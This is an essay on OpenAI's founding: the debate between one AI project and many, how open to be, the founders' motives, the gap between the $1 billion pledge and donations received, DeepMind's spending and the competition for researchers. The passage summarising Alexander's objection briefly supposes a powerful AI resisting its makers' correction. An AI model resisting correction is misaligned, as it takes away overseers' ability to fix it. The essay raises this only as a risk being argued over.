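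The main argument for a single AI project is that it would have time to be careful. With no competitors, it could stop when its system started to look dangerous and test it for a year, or even five, without fearing that a less careful team would finish first. The people who best understand the risks would all be working on the same system. And if the project published little, it would not give careless people its methods.

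The obvious weakness of a singleton is that everything depends on whoever controls the project, and no rival can correct their mistakes. DeepMind could offer little reassurance about this, because Google owned it and the only board of outsiders had met once. A singleton also needs everyone else's consent, but by 2015 Facebook had its own laboratory and Google had a second one, Google Brain. Mallaby compares OpenAI's founding to the biblical Fall for people who believed in the singleton, which makes the field sound more united than it had been.

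In February 2016 Musk wrote to Brockman that a DeepMind victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". According to Isaacson, Musk and Altman had discussed over dinner the year before whether a few AI systems controlled by big corporations would be safer than many independent ones, and had decided that many competing systems would keep one another in check. Musk wanted something like Linux, the free operating system that no single company controls. He also wanted AI to be an extension of individual people's wills, so that it would be less likely to develop goals of its own.

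Altman defended this view when Levy asked whether OpenAI would be empowering a villain who used its work. He replied that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. He added that if there were only one enormously powerful AI and it went wrong, nothing could counteract it.

This works if the AIs are of similar strength, if people can control them, and if defending is about as easy as attacking. The last condition is doubtful. Having many well-behaved AIs offers little protection if one other AI can help someone do irreversible damage. The singleton protects well against careless outsiders but poorly against the people who manage it. In 2015, neither side had an answer to the other's main worry.

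Hassabis has since given up, at least in public, on a single project to build powerful AI. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he proposes a standards body that would test models from all the leading laboratories up to 30 days before release. Laboratories would take part voluntarily at first, but passing the tests would later become compulsory for the American market.

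### How open would OpenAI be?

The founders were less committed to publishing their work than they sounded, though their belief in many AIs seemed to require it. Altman's June plan included an "ongoing conversation" about what to release as open source (code that anyone may use and change). In the December announcement, OpenAI said it would strongly encourage researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Altman went further, telling Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone.

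The wording of the announcement changed too. Three days before the launch, Musk and Altman exchanged drafts that both said AI should not be too concentrated. The published version left this out and said that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) copied that text on the day of the launch. OpenAI's present page omits "safely". Alexander quoted the sentence without that word on December 17, so OpenAI may have removed it within a week, unless he shortened the quotation himself.

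Alexander's essay became the standard objection to the founders' plan. He imagines two AI builders, a careful one willing to test a system for years and a careless one that simply wants to finish first. The careless builder works faster, so the careful one needs a head start to win, which it might get if the best researchers choose to join it. But if the careful builder publishes its methods, it loses its head start, because the careless one can download them and skip the tests.

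He relies on two assumptions. The first is a hard takeoff, meaning a very rapid rise in AI's intelligence, for which he draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and on evolution. He estimates that evolution took 20 million years to get from cows to early humans with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to humans with nuclear weapons. Once the basic design exists, simply making it bigger might make it much more intelligent. The second assumption is that powerful AI is hard to control. Programs do what their programmers wrote, which is often not what they meant, and a system smarter than its makers might resist correction. Tests on a weak version would not prove that a much stronger one was safe.

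If both assumptions hold, openness risks human extinction to prevent a monopoly, which Alexander thought was far less bad. The comparison with evolution is suggestive at best, because engineers do not work the way evolution does. AI has so far advanced more slowly than it would in a hard takeoff, and in 2026 Mallaby called the leading laboratories' models "super close", but this does not rule out a sudden jump later.

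On January 2, 2016, Musk received an email from a sender whose name has since been redacted, recommending the essay and calling OpenAI's approach dangerous. He forwarded it to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Sutskever replied the same morning, summarising the argument fairly and not disputing it. He wrote that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, it would make sense to "start being less open". He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term, because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup".

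That reply answers Alexander's objection but undermines much of the founders' own case. If OpenAI stopped sharing as its systems became powerful, the many equal AIs that were supposed to restrain one another would not exist at that point. One leading laboratory would be keeping its work secret, much as Hassabis had wanted, but with different people in charge. Brockman gave a milder version of the reply to a *Wired* fact-checker in March 2016, saying that giving away all research might not be best in the longer term. Musk later complained that he had created OpenAI as an open-source counterweight to Google, but his complaint leaves out that he had agreed to Sutskever's plan.

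Hibbard (2016) defended openness on different grounds in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. He replied to Alexander that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing resources, so a careless amateur could not simply download the plans and run them. Hibbard's main aim was to turn public opinion against large secret AI projects. But if he was right about compute, ordinary people could not run the most powerful systems either, and published research would be most useful to organisations with huge data centres, including Google. Sutskever worried about the same danger, that somebody unscrupulous might have an "overwhelming amount of hardware".

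Krakovna (2016) reported in *Clopen AI* that August that safety researchers disagreed among themselves. Many people feared concentrating the power to create AGI and choose its values, and she asked which parts of the research should be open and which closed. OpenAI's own language moved towards Sutskever's position. By the time it had 60 full-time staff, probably in 2017, OpenAI was promising on its mission page to distribute AGI's benefits as widely and evenly as possible, which a laboratory can do without sharing the technology itself.

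### Resentment, ambition and recruitment

Biographers and reporters have suggested less idealistic motives, most of them Musk's. He had tried and failed to buy DeepMind himself. Isaacson describes a call in which Musk told Hassabis that Page should not control the future of AI. Metz and colleagues write that anger at losing DeepMind helped drive Musk to build his own laboratory. Mallaby emphasises Musk's "will to win" and his wish to be the century's dominant industrialist. He also reports that Musk began calling Hassabis an evil genius, citing his past work on a computer game called *Evil Genius*.

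| Suggested motive | Evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of Google controlling AGI | Emails from May 2015 onwards | Documents |
| Quarrel with Page | Musk's testimony and guests' accounts | Recollection |
| Anger at losing DeepMind | Interviews with people involved | Recollection |
| Dislike of Hassabis | Remarks reported by Mallaby | Recollection |
| Personal ambition | Mallaby's judgement of Musk; Musk's demands in 2017 | Interpretation, with later documents |
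| Attracting researchers | Emails of December 2015 and January 2016 | Documents |

Resentment probably made Musk keener to found OpenAI, but his fear of AI came first. He became worried in 2012, when Hassabis told him that superintelligent machines could endanger even a colony on Mars. In his emails of February 2016, he expressed fear of DeepMind, which he said was causing him "extreme mental stress", and did not mention a grudge. In 2017, according to OpenAI's account of the emails, he demanded majority ownership and full control of a for-profit OpenAI. This is only weak evidence that ambition motivated him at the start, because by then he had spent almost two years on the project.

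Mallaby's judgements also need some caution, since he spoke to Hassabis at length but never interviewed Altman. Still, he is right that Altman suggested the rival laboratory to Musk, as the email of May 25 shows. Altman's motives are harder to establish. He gave himself one of the five seats in the June plan but expected to find someone else to run the team. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, reporters who investigated him argue that warning people about the danger of his product turned out to be a good way to sell it and an even better way to recruit.

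The emails support the claim about recruiting. Musk told Altman three days before the launch that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent", and he admitted in his draft that OpenAI would pay less than its competitors. The founders may have been sincere about Google, but they could also offer researchers a moral purpose at no cost. On launch day, with DeepMind reportedly preparing large counteroffers, Altman wrote to Musk that the recruits felt great and were saying that DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side.

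## How much of the $1 billion pledge arrived, and how did OpenAI's budget compare with DeepMind's?

OpenAI received about $133 million of the $1 billion pledged at its launch, and until 2019 it spent the money almost as fast as it came in. DeepMind spent more than $133 million in 2016 alone, and in 2017 it spent about fifteen times as much as OpenAI. Google covered DeepMind's losses throughout, and in 2019 it wrote off a debt larger than the $1 billion pledged to OpenAI.

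### How $100 million became $1 billion

Altman and Brockman first planned to raise $100 million, according to OpenAI's (2024) post responding to Musk's lawsuit. On November 22, 2015, Brockman sent Musk a draft of the launch announcement. Musk replied that evening that OpenAI needed "a much bigger number than $100M to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with what Google or Facebook were spending. He suggested announcing a $1 billion commitment, added "This is real", and promised to cover whatever others didn't provide.

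Musk had a point that $100 million would look small. DeepMind's expenses for 2015 were £54.2 million (roughly $80 million), so OpenAI's original target would have covered them for little more than a year. Google was also paying for Google Brain. Musk could not have known DeepMind's figure, because the company had not yet filed its accounts for that year.

The email is good evidence of rivalry, since Musk gave Google's spending as a reason at the time, but it is weaker evidence of a race. Musk was changing what OpenAI would announce, during a discussion about winning over recruits and the public, and he did not suggest spending ten times as much. In the announcement three weeks later, OpenAI said it expected to spend only "a tiny fraction of this in the next few years".

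The announcement credited the $1 billion to the donors as a group, without saying how much each had promised or when they would pay. One donor, Thiel, had also backed DeepMind. As far as the emails show, the founders had promises rather than a large fund to draw on, and the largest promise was Musk's private offer to make up any shortfall.

### What arrived

ProPublica's *Openai Inc* collects the figures from the nonprofit's yearly tax returns. Donations were $13.8 million in 2016, $33.2 million in 2017, $49.9 million in 2018, $33.6 million in 2019, $2.7 million in 2020 and $3,066 in 2021. They total $133.2 million, about 13 percent of the pledge. Later returns add another $5 million, nearly all from 2023.

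The fundraising went fairly well by the standard of the original plan. OpenAI had received $96.9 million by the end of 2018, very close to the $100 million that Altman and Brockman had wanted before Musk's email, though far short of the $1 billion they announced.

The prediction about a "tiny fraction" was also roughly right. OpenAI spent $91.5 million from 2016 to 2018, about 9 percent of the $1 billion, but that was 94 percent of the donations it had received. At the end of 2018 its net assets (what it owned minus what it owed) were $2.2 million, enough for about two weeks at that year's rate of spending. Its position was probably a little less precarious than this suggests, because it held $25.9 million in assets and may not have had to pay all of its $23.8 million in liabilities at once.

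OpenAI tried to raise $100 million in 2018 but raised just under $50 million, according to a report from the trial, *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017*. The 2018 tax return gives a matching total of $49.9 million, which makes the year look better than it was. *Schedule O*, a supplement to the return, explains that $20 million of this came from one donor or group of donors who pledged it in 2017 and paid it in 2018. OpenAI counted the money in 2018 for tax purposes and in 2017 in its financial statements.

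Excluding that $20 million, OpenAI raised about $30 million in 2018, less than a third of its target. If donations are counted in the year they were promised, they fell from about $53 million in 2017 to about $30 million in 2018, whereas in the tax returns they rose by half. Donors may also have promised money in 2018 that they paid in 2019, in which case the drop was smaller.

The nonprofit received $33.6 million in donations in 2019, the year OpenAI set up its capped-profit company. The nonprofit's expenses dropped to $3.3 million that year and its net assets rose to $30.8 million, so most of the year's donations were still unspent in December. Less than $100 million of the $133.2 million had therefore paid for the laboratory while it was purely a nonprofit.

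### Musk's share

Musk has given several figures for his own contribution. In March 2023 he wrote on Twitter that he had donated about $100 million, as Fortune reported. He later lowered this to about $50 million, and an account of his claims in the lawsuit put it at $44 million. OpenAI wrote in a March 2024 post that it had received "less than $45M" from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

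At the trial on April 29, 2026, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt asked Musk whether he had contributed anywhere near $1 billion. Musk replied that he had also given his reputation and ideas, and that OpenAI would not exist without him. When the judge told him to answer the question, he said, "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million" (Bloomberg, *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, 2026). He also conceded that he had mentioned a commitment of up to a billion dollars. According to *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars* (2026), his deposition indicated that the $100 million figure was a mistake.

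The best figure for Musk's donations is $38 million. He stated it under oath, even though he had reason to prefer a higher one because he was suing over what had become of the money. OpenAI's "less than $45M" is consistent with this but is only an upper limit. OpenAI's two figures also fit the tax returns, which show $138.2 million in donations by the end of 2023.

Rent may explain part of the gap between $38 million and $44 million. Musk made his last quarterly gift of $5 million in May 2017 but kept paying for an OpenAI office until 2020, and those payments may be counted differently in the two figures.

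Musk gave $38 million, about 29 percent of the donations OpenAI received through 2021. He probably provided more than half of the $47 million donated in 2016 and 2017, since his regular gifts ended in the middle of that period. OpenAI therefore depended heavily on one person while it was hiring its first staff.

He also fell far short of his promise. Other donors gave about $95 million, which left more than $900 million for him to cover, and he paid about 4 percent of that. It is less clear whether he broke the promise, because he had set no deadline, OpenAI did not expect to need most of the money for years, and he testified that he began to lose trust in the other founders around 2017. The reason made little difference to OpenAI's budget, because the founders had announced $1 billion based on an offer they had no obvious way to enforce.

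### The other donors

Charities do not have to publish their donors' names with their tax returns, so the list is incomplete. The trial report about the 2018 fundraising drive names these major donors, without sums:

| Donor | Who was behind it |
|---|---|
| Aphorism Foundation | Reid Hoffman |
| Good Ventures Foundation | Dustin Moskovitz, whom Altman had proposed as one of OpenAI's five governors |
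| Gabe Newell | Head of the games company Valve |
| Amazon Web Services | Amazon's cloud business |
| Alameda Research | The trading firm of Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud |
| Fidelity Charitable | Unnamed individuals |

Fidelity Charitable runs donor-advised funds. A person gives money to one of these funds, takes the tax deduction and later recommends which charity should receive the money. The charity's records may show only Fidelity's name.

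Moskovitz's gift is one of the better documented. Open Philanthropy, which advised his foundation, announced in 2017 that it was recommending $30 million for OpenAI over three years. OpenAI's tax return for that year lists Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, as a director, so the donation came with a say in how OpenAI was run.

Some of the money reached OpenAI through another charity. Cause IQ's *Program areas at OpenAI* records a gift of $16.0 million in 2017 from YC Org, a charity connected with Altman's Y Combinator. That was nearly half of what OpenAI received that year. YC Org's donors may have included people who also gave to OpenAI directly, so adding up the sums that individual donors say they gave could count the same money twice. The total on OpenAI's tax returns is more reliable.

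Thiel and Infosys were in the 2015 announcement, but neither is on the trial report's list. They may have given smaller amounts, given through a fund, or never given at all. OpenAI's funders in 2018 were rather different from the group that had publicly pledged money.

### Microsoft's offer of cheap compute

Besides donations, OpenAI had help from Microsoft. In September 2016 Microsoft offered it $60 million of compute on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, for $10 million over three years. OpenAI would owe the full $10 million even if it used less than $10 million worth. It would also test several Microsoft products, including software for building neural networks, and "evangelize" them to other researchers and developers. Altman would help announce the partnership at a Microsoft event with the company's chief executive, Satya Nadella.

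Altman sent the terms to Musk, who replied that they made him nauseous. Musk objected to the evangelizing requirement and wanted Microsoft to donate spare computing time without a contract, so either side could stop at any time. Altman said he had reacted the same way and that Microsoft had already agreed to drop the evangelizing requirement. But OpenAI's researchers wanted more certainty that the machines would be available when they needed them, which a donation without a contract could not provide.

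Four days after the first offer, Musk's aide Sam Teller reported that Microsoft would now do the deal "for a full $50m". OpenAI would no longer have to promote anything, and either side could end the agreement at any time. Musk accepted, provided Microsoft did not use OpenAI in its active marketing.

It is unclear what the $50 million referred to. It equals the discount in the original offer, so Microsoft may have kept the price and dropped its conditions. It could also have meant a gift of $50 million in compute. The emails do not show how much of the compute OpenAI eventually used.

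On either reading, the offer was very large for a laboratory that spent $11.2 million in all of 2016. At Microsoft's list prices, the discount was worth more than all of Musk's donations. Large customers often pay less than list price, and the compute presumably cost Microsoft even less to provide, so the discount was really worth less than $50 million. If OpenAI bought compute at this discount, its expenses would understate the resources it was using.

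Microsoft's reasons were commercial. Its stated goals in the draft terms were to speed up deep learning on Azure, attract a new set of developers and get publicity. Amazon Web Services, Azure's main competitor, was already one of OpenAI's donors. OpenAI was therefore benefiting from a second rivalry, between cloud computing companies that could gain from supporting it whether or not they believed in AGI. This rivalry was one way a laboratory with modest donations could work on a larger scale than its income suggests.

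### Three figures for DeepMind's loss in 2016

Journalists reported DeepMind's yearly accounts in different ways, so its 2016 loss is given as £164 million, £123.5 million or £94 million. These figures measure different things, and the first can be reconciled with the last in a few steps.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Expenses | £164 million |
| Less revenue | £40.2 million |
| Operating loss | £123.5 million |
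| Plus other costs, probably interest | About £3 million |
| Loss before tax | £126.6 million |
| Less a tax credit, probably | About £33 million |
| Loss for the year | £94 million |

The £164 million is DeepMind's spending, not its loss. Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research* (2017) gives an operating loss of £123.5 million, and City A.M.'s *Google’s DeepMind tripled its multimillion pound spending on artificial intelligence tech talent* (2017) gives both the £164 million in spending and a £94 million loss. Business Insider's *Google's cutting edge artificial intelligence unit is costing millions* gives the loss before tax and converts it to $164 million, so the spending in pounds is easy to confuse with the loss in dollars.

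The tax credit is an inference. Research companies that lose money can often claim tax relief or pass their losses to a profitable company in the same group, and DeepMind belonged to a very profitable one. City A.M.'s figures for 2015 show a similar gap between expenses of £54 million and a loss of £34 million, with no revenue.

Expenses are the best measure for comparing DeepMind with OpenAI. All of DeepMind's 2016 revenue came from work for other parts of Alphabet, so subtracting it from expenses would treat one of Google's payments to DeepMind as income from an outside customer.

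### Spending year by year

The table uses pounds for DeepMind and dollars for OpenAI, as each organisation filed them. The losses are after tax.

| Year | DeepMind's expenses | DeepMind's revenue | DeepMind's loss | OpenAI's donations | OpenAI's spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | £38.2M | None | — | — | — |
| 2015 | £54.2M | None | — | — | — |
| 2016 | £164M | £40.2M | £94M | $13.8M | $11.2M |
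| 2017 | £333.8M | £54.4M | £302.2M | $33.2M | $28.7M |
| 2018 | About £570M | £102.8M | £470.2M | $49.9M | $51.5M |
| 2019 | £717M | £265.5M | £476.6M | $33.6M | $3.3M (nonprofit only) |

DeepMind's 2018 expenses are an estimate, calculated by adding its revenue and loss. The same method overstates its 2017 expenses by about 7 percent, so the 2018 figure may be somewhat off. The 2019 expenses are from City A.M.'s *Google AI unit reports huge losses* (2020).

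The last figure for OpenAI covers only the nonprofit, which scaled back its activities once the for-profit company existed (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*). The company did not have to file a public return, so the tax returns are a reasonable guide to the laboratory's costs only through 2018.

The year 2017 gives the cleanest comparison, because total expenses are available for both. Business Insider converted DeepMind's £333.8 million into $433 million, at about $1.30 to the pound:

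£333.8 million × 1.30 ≈ $433 million

$433 million ÷ $28.7 million ≈ 15

DeepMind spent 14 times as much as OpenAI at an exchange rate of $1.20 to the pound and 16 times as much at $1.40, so the exchange rate makes little difference to the comparison.

At $1.30 to the pound, the ratio of DeepMind's spending to OpenAI's was about 19 in 2016 and between 14 and 15 in 2018. OpenAI was therefore catching up slightly in relative terms, but the gap in dollars grew from about $200 million in 2016 to about $400 million in 2017 and nearly $700 million in 2018. That widening gap was a serious problem if progress came from the largest experiments, but OpenAI could compete on a fifteenth of the budget if progress came mostly from a few good ideas.

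OpenAI's budget was smaller than DeepMind's mostly because it had fewer staff. Hassabis said in 2017 that DeepMind had around 700 employees, while Sutskever counted 55 people at OpenAI that July. Dividing each budget by those numbers gives roughly $620,000 a person at DeepMind and $520,000 at OpenAI. These averages are rough because both organisations were growing quickly, but OpenAI does not seem to have spent much less per person.

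DeepMind's expenses tripled in 2016, OpenAI's first full year, but the accounts offer little evidence that the two are connected. City A.M. attributed the rise largely to the wage bill in a highly competitive field. Facebook, Amazon and others had been driving up wages there since before OpenAI existed. Part of the increase may also have come from a change in what Google charged DeepMind.

### What the accounts leave out

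DeepMind's 2016 accounts include a "management service fee" of £41.1 million, which covers costs including property and the running and maintenance of its computer systems. In 2015, staff costs were £44.2 million out of total expenses of £54.2 million, leaving £10 million for everything else. The fee must therefore have risen by at least £31 million in 2016, more than a quarter of the total increase in expenses. DeepMind may have started using far more compute, or Google may have started charging for services it had previously provided free.

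DeepMind's fee in 2016 nearly cancelled out the £40.2 million that other parts of Alphabet paid it for its work. Companies in the same group set such charges between themselves, so neither amount is good evidence of what the services would have cost on the open market.

This makes DeepMind's use of compute very hard to estimate. Sutskever believed in 2017 that DeepMind had rented thousands of GPUs from Google Brain for AlphaGo. The accounts do not show what Google charged for them, or how much of the cost of designing chips and building data centres that charge covered. An outside laboratory would have had to pay enough to cover those costs. If Google charged DeepMind less, the true gap with OpenAI was wider than fifteen to one.

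Each laboratory's spending breakdown fits this explanation. Staff costs were about 60 percent of DeepMind's expenses in 2017 and about 70 percent in 2018. At OpenAI, salaries and wages fell from about half of spending in 2017 to about a quarter in 2018, while other spending rose from $14 million to $38 million. Compute is probably the main reason, since OpenAI had to buy it. But OpenAI's recorded wages also fell slightly in dollars in 2018, even though it was planning to add staff, so they may not include all of its pay.

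Other omissions make the gap look wider than it was. OpenAI's expenses would not include Microsoft's discount, and under US tax rules, charities leave donated services and free use of offices or equipment out of their reported donations. Some OpenAI staff also received shares in Y Combinator's startups, at no cost to OpenAI. By contrast, DeepMind's staff costs presumably include the Alphabet shares it gave employees, according to Quartz.

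DeepMind also paid for work that had little to do with a contest over AGI. It employed doctors and had bought a small health technology company for £1.4 million. Some of its engineers worked on cooling Google's data centres and improving the Google Assistant. In 2017 it gave £8.1 million to universities, including University College London and New York University, and a spokeswoman said the grants had no conditions. The grants equalled more than a third of OpenAI's spending that year.

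DeepMind's budget in 2017 was about fifteen times OpenAI's, but that ratio is only a rough guide to the resources each laboratory could put into AGI. Nobody can reliably estimate the total. The largest item missing from the budgets is probably the free or discounted compute available to each laboratory, and Google could supply far more of it than Microsoft had offered OpenAI.

### Modest by different standards

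OpenAI was trying to outdo Google on a much smaller budget. It ran for all of 2018 on $51.5 million, about as much as Alphabet earned in a single day in 2016, when it earned $19 billion over the year. That was still an unusually large budget for a research charity, and few university groups could have spent as much on AI. It was small only in comparison with the budgets of the companies OpenAI had chosen as competitors and with the $1 billion pledge it had announced.

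In October 2025, OpenAI valued the nonprofit's stake in the company at $130 billion, nearly a thousand times all the donations the nonprofit received through 2021. Beaty reports that in March 2026 the nonprofit pledged to give away $1 billion within a year, the same amount its founders had failed to raise.

DeepMind's operating loss in 2016 was less than 1 percent of Alphabet's profit, but an independent DeepMind could hardly have sustained it. The company had raised about $50 million from investors before the sale, which would have lasted less than three months at its 2016 rate of spending, and it had no substantial outside income.

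Google lent DeepMind much of the money. At the end of 2018, DeepMind had £1.04 billion of debt due within a year, including an £883 million loan from its owner, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* (2019). The loan was close to DeepMind's combined losses for the previous three years, about £866 million. DeepMind's revenue was £102.8 million, most of it from Google, so it had no prospect of repaying the loan itself.

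Google's Irish subsidiary waived £1.1 billion ($1.5 billion) of DeepMind's debt in 2019, along with the interest, according to Bloomberg's *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount*. That was eleven times what OpenAI's donors gave in six years. Google also agreed to keep funding DeepMind for at least another year after the accounts were approved. This formal commitment was short, and DeepMind depended on Google even more than OpenAI had depended on Musk, but Google could afford to renew it for as long as it wanted a laboratory.

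## How did the two laboratories compete for researchers?

OpenAI paid large sums to a few well-known researchers and hired many of the others for less than they could have earned elsewhere. It also offered a mission, the freedom to publish and shares in other companies. Google tried hard to keep Sutskever, and Altman believed that DeepMind would make offers to everyone else OpenAI had recruited. But Facebook and Apple also wanted such researchers, and salaries had been rising since before OpenAI existed.

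### Why a few dozen people mattered

In January 2014 Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer at the University of Montreal, estimated that the world had only about 50 experts in the technique, many of them graduate students. About a dozen worked at DeepMind, according to MIT Technology Review's *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* (2014). When Altman proposed a new laboratory sixteen months later, he also had a "top ~50" in mind.

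The number of AI experts depends on who counts as one. Element AI, a Canadian laboratory, estimated in 2018 that 22,000 people could do serious AI research, about twice as many as a year earlier. But OpenAI and DeepMind most wanted people who could invent new methods, and training them took years. Bengio planned to increase his group from four graduate students to 15 in 2014, but the new students would not finish training in time for laboratories hiring in 2015.

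In February 2016, Sutskever told Musk that the key ideas for AI were still missing and that top people produced such ideas. He thought massive computer clusters were well worth having but less important. Sutskever was one of those top people, so he had a personal interest in this view, and by 2017 he put much more weight on compute. But OpenAI's first budget fits what he wrote. Its tax return for 2016, available on the nonprofit-filings website Siviq, shows $7.1 million in staff costs and $2.3 million for cloud computing.

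Hiring a famous researcher also made it easier to hire others. The startup founder Chris Nicholson said that a company hiring a star was also hiring "everyone they attract" (Metz, 2018, *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations*).

### December 11, 2015

OpenAI planned to announce its existence on the afternoon of December 11. At 11:30 that morning, Altman wrote to Musk that he had just heard DeepMind would try to kill OpenAI the next day by making "massive counteroffers" to everyone there. He said DeepMind had been cornering people at NIPS, the field's main yearly conference, and asked whether Musk objected to raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year before the offers came. Altman thought the mission already motivated the recruits, but he wanted to show them that OpenAI would look after them.

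Musk replied by asking whether Sutskever had given a solid yes, and offered to call anyone who seemed uncertain. He did not mention the raises. At 12:15 Altman answered that Sutskever, who was to be OpenAI's research director, had just given his word. Twenty minutes later he told Musk that the announcement would go out at 1:30. The next day OpenAI raised salaries by $100,000 and asked the founding team to promise to ignore all counteroffers.

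Altman is the only source for DeepMind's plan to bid for the whole team. He was repeating what an unnamed person had told him, and it supported his case for higher pay. Neither DeepMind nor Google seems to have given an account, and the released emails do not show clearly whether the offers ever came.

The attempt to keep Sutskever is much better documented. In February 2016 Brockman worried about what would happen if Google offered another recruit "the numbers they threw at Ilya". Sutskever testified in May 2026 that Google had offered him $6 million a year. The blog post reporting this, Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Musk v. Altman trial week 3* (2026), adds that the job was at DeepMind. Musk testified that Page and Brin had repeatedly tried to persuade Sutskever to stay, and that Page never spoke to Musk again (Emirates 24|7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*). Both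 men's testimony fits Mallaby's account of DeepMind's effort to keep Sutskever. DeepMind may have planned to bid for everyone, but that rumour could easily have grown out of a determined effort to keep one man.

### The pay framework

Brockman set out OpenAI's pay in an email to Musk on February 21, 2016. He was making the first full-time offers since the launch and did not feel comfortable deciding alone. OpenAI had first offered the founding team $175,000 a year each, then raised this to $275,000. They also received a 0.25 percent share in YC stock. New recruits would get $175,000 plus a yearly bonus of $125,000, or the same value in YC or SpaceX stock. Brockman wanted to keep salaries mostly flat and reward performance through the bonus, which could fall to zero or rise well above $125,000.

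The YC stock was hard to value because recruits would have to wait about eight years to sell it. Brockman took 20 percent off its future value for each year of waiting. On this method, a $125,000 bonus was equivalent to a 0.12 percent stake that would be worth about $750,000 at the end:

$750,000 × 0.8⁸ ≈ $126,000

Brockman noted that the larger number sounded much more impressive. If he was measuring both stakes in the same way, the founding team's 0.25 percent was worth about $260,000, nearly as much as their salary. But that value depended on the success of young startups, and the team could not spend it in the meantime.

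He also listed what competitors were paying. The table compares his figures with the pay on OpenAI's tax return, which names only officers and the best-paid staff. The $6 million figure comes from Sutskever's later testimony.

| Researcher | Pay or offer elsewhere | Pay from OpenAI in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | $6 million a year from Google | $1.9 million |
| Wojciech Zaremba | About $1.25 million a year from Facebook, by word of mouth only | Not listed |
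| Andrew Tulloch | $800,000 a year at Facebook, much of it in stock | Not listed |
| Ian Goodfellow | $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock a year at Google | $808,243 |
| John Schulman | $250,000 a year from DeepMind, which he thought he could easily raise to $300,000 | $275,000 |

Apple was offering people $550,000 in cash, though Brockman doubted that anyone good was accepting. DeepMind's offer to Schulman was the lowest on the list, and OpenAI slightly exceeded it. One offer is weak evidence, but it does not fit well with the idea that DeepMind was making massive offers to everyone. Facebook and Google itself were stronger competitors to OpenAI on pay than DeepMind was.

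Brockman considered Goodfellow the best person at Google Brain and one of the two best scientists OpenAI had not yet hired. He planned to offer Goodfellow the same terms as the founding team. Musk replied within hours that OpenAI should go higher, because without the best people it would "get whipped by Deepmind". The tax return shows that Goodfellow received a salary of $208,243, about nine months' pay at $275,000 a year, and a bonus of $600,000. The bonus equaled a year of the Google stock he was giving up, so OpenAI seems to have matched it deliberately, and he did not take a pay cut in his first year.

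Sutskever accepted less money to join OpenAI, which paid him a salary of $900,000 and a bonus of $1 million, together less than a third of what he says Google offered. That is consistent with what he told Metz in 2018, long before the lawsuit, that he had turned down "multiple times" what he accepted. He later testified that his shares in OpenAI were worth $7 billion.

Three of the 52 people OpenAI employed during 2016, Sutskever, Goodfellow and the roboticist Pieter Abbeel, accounted for 44 percent of its staff costs that year. Abbeel received $425,000 for about half a year. Brockman earned $175,000, the original offer. OpenAI therefore kept to his plan for mostly flat salaries, except for its star researchers.

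### What OpenAI offered besides pay

Some researchers cared about other things more than money. Bengio had stayed at his university when Hinton and LeCun took jobs at Google and Facebook. He said he didn't think earning ten times more would make him happier, and he valued the freedom to choose his own work and think about very long-term goals.

In November 2015 Brockman wanted OpenAI's announcement to present it as a neutral group that collaborated widely, because he thought this was the best way to become a leading research institution. According to Metz, OpenAI recruited idealists by promising to share much of its work and avoid creating technology that could endanger people. The promise to share also had practical appeal, since researchers build their reputations on published work. Musk wanted a significant result within six to nine months so that "key talent around the world" would take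 notice.

Openness gave OpenAI less of an advantage over DeepMind than over a secretive company such as Apple. DeepMind's researchers had been publishing papers and attending conferences since before Google bought it. DeepMind also had its own mission, and researchers who wanted to work on AGI could already do so there.

Large technology companies usually gave researchers company stock, but OpenAI, as a nonprofit, had none to give. Through Altman and Musk, it could instead offer its staff stock in YC and SpaceX, which few charities could have arranged.

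Musk's reputation helped too, since his name and money presumably made an untested laboratory look safer to join. He testified in 2026 that he had "recruited the key people", but his lawsuit gave him a reason to claim more of the credit, and the emails suggest that the work was shared. Brockman sent out the offer letters, Altman reported Sutskever's promise, and Musk offered to make calls. Musk may well have persuaded Sutskever earlier, though.

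On launch day he also advised the new staff to look for brilliant people who had not yet finished a degree, and to hire them before they made a breakthrough. This would be cheaper because such people would not yet have million-dollar offers from Facebook.

### Where this failed

Tulloch was close to accepting OpenAI's offer in February 2016 but worried about the size of the pay cut. Brockman asked Musk whether to tell Tulloch to come only if he was excited enough to accept the lower pay. The emails don't show what Tulloch decided. Brockman thought OpenAI might already have lost one candidate over an internship. OpenAI paid interns $9,000 a month, while Facebook paid the same and provided free housing, and Google paid about $11,000.

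OpenAI's mission also did little to draw people away from DeepMind, as far as the emails show. Brockman described Alex Graves, the other top scientist on his list, as "a DeepMind loyalist". None of the candidates in that email was leaving DeepMind.

OpenAI lost several important researchers in 2017. Goodfellow went back to Google after 11 months. Abbeel and two colleagues left to start a robotics company, Embodied Intelligence, though Abbeel later returned as a part-time adviser. Goodfellow and Abbeel had been two of OpenAI's three best-paid researchers, and both had left full-time work there by the end of its second year. Metz gives no reason for Goodfellow's return. Pay may have contributed, because his 2016 total included a signing bonus that would not normally recur, but he had told OpenAI that money was not his main concern.

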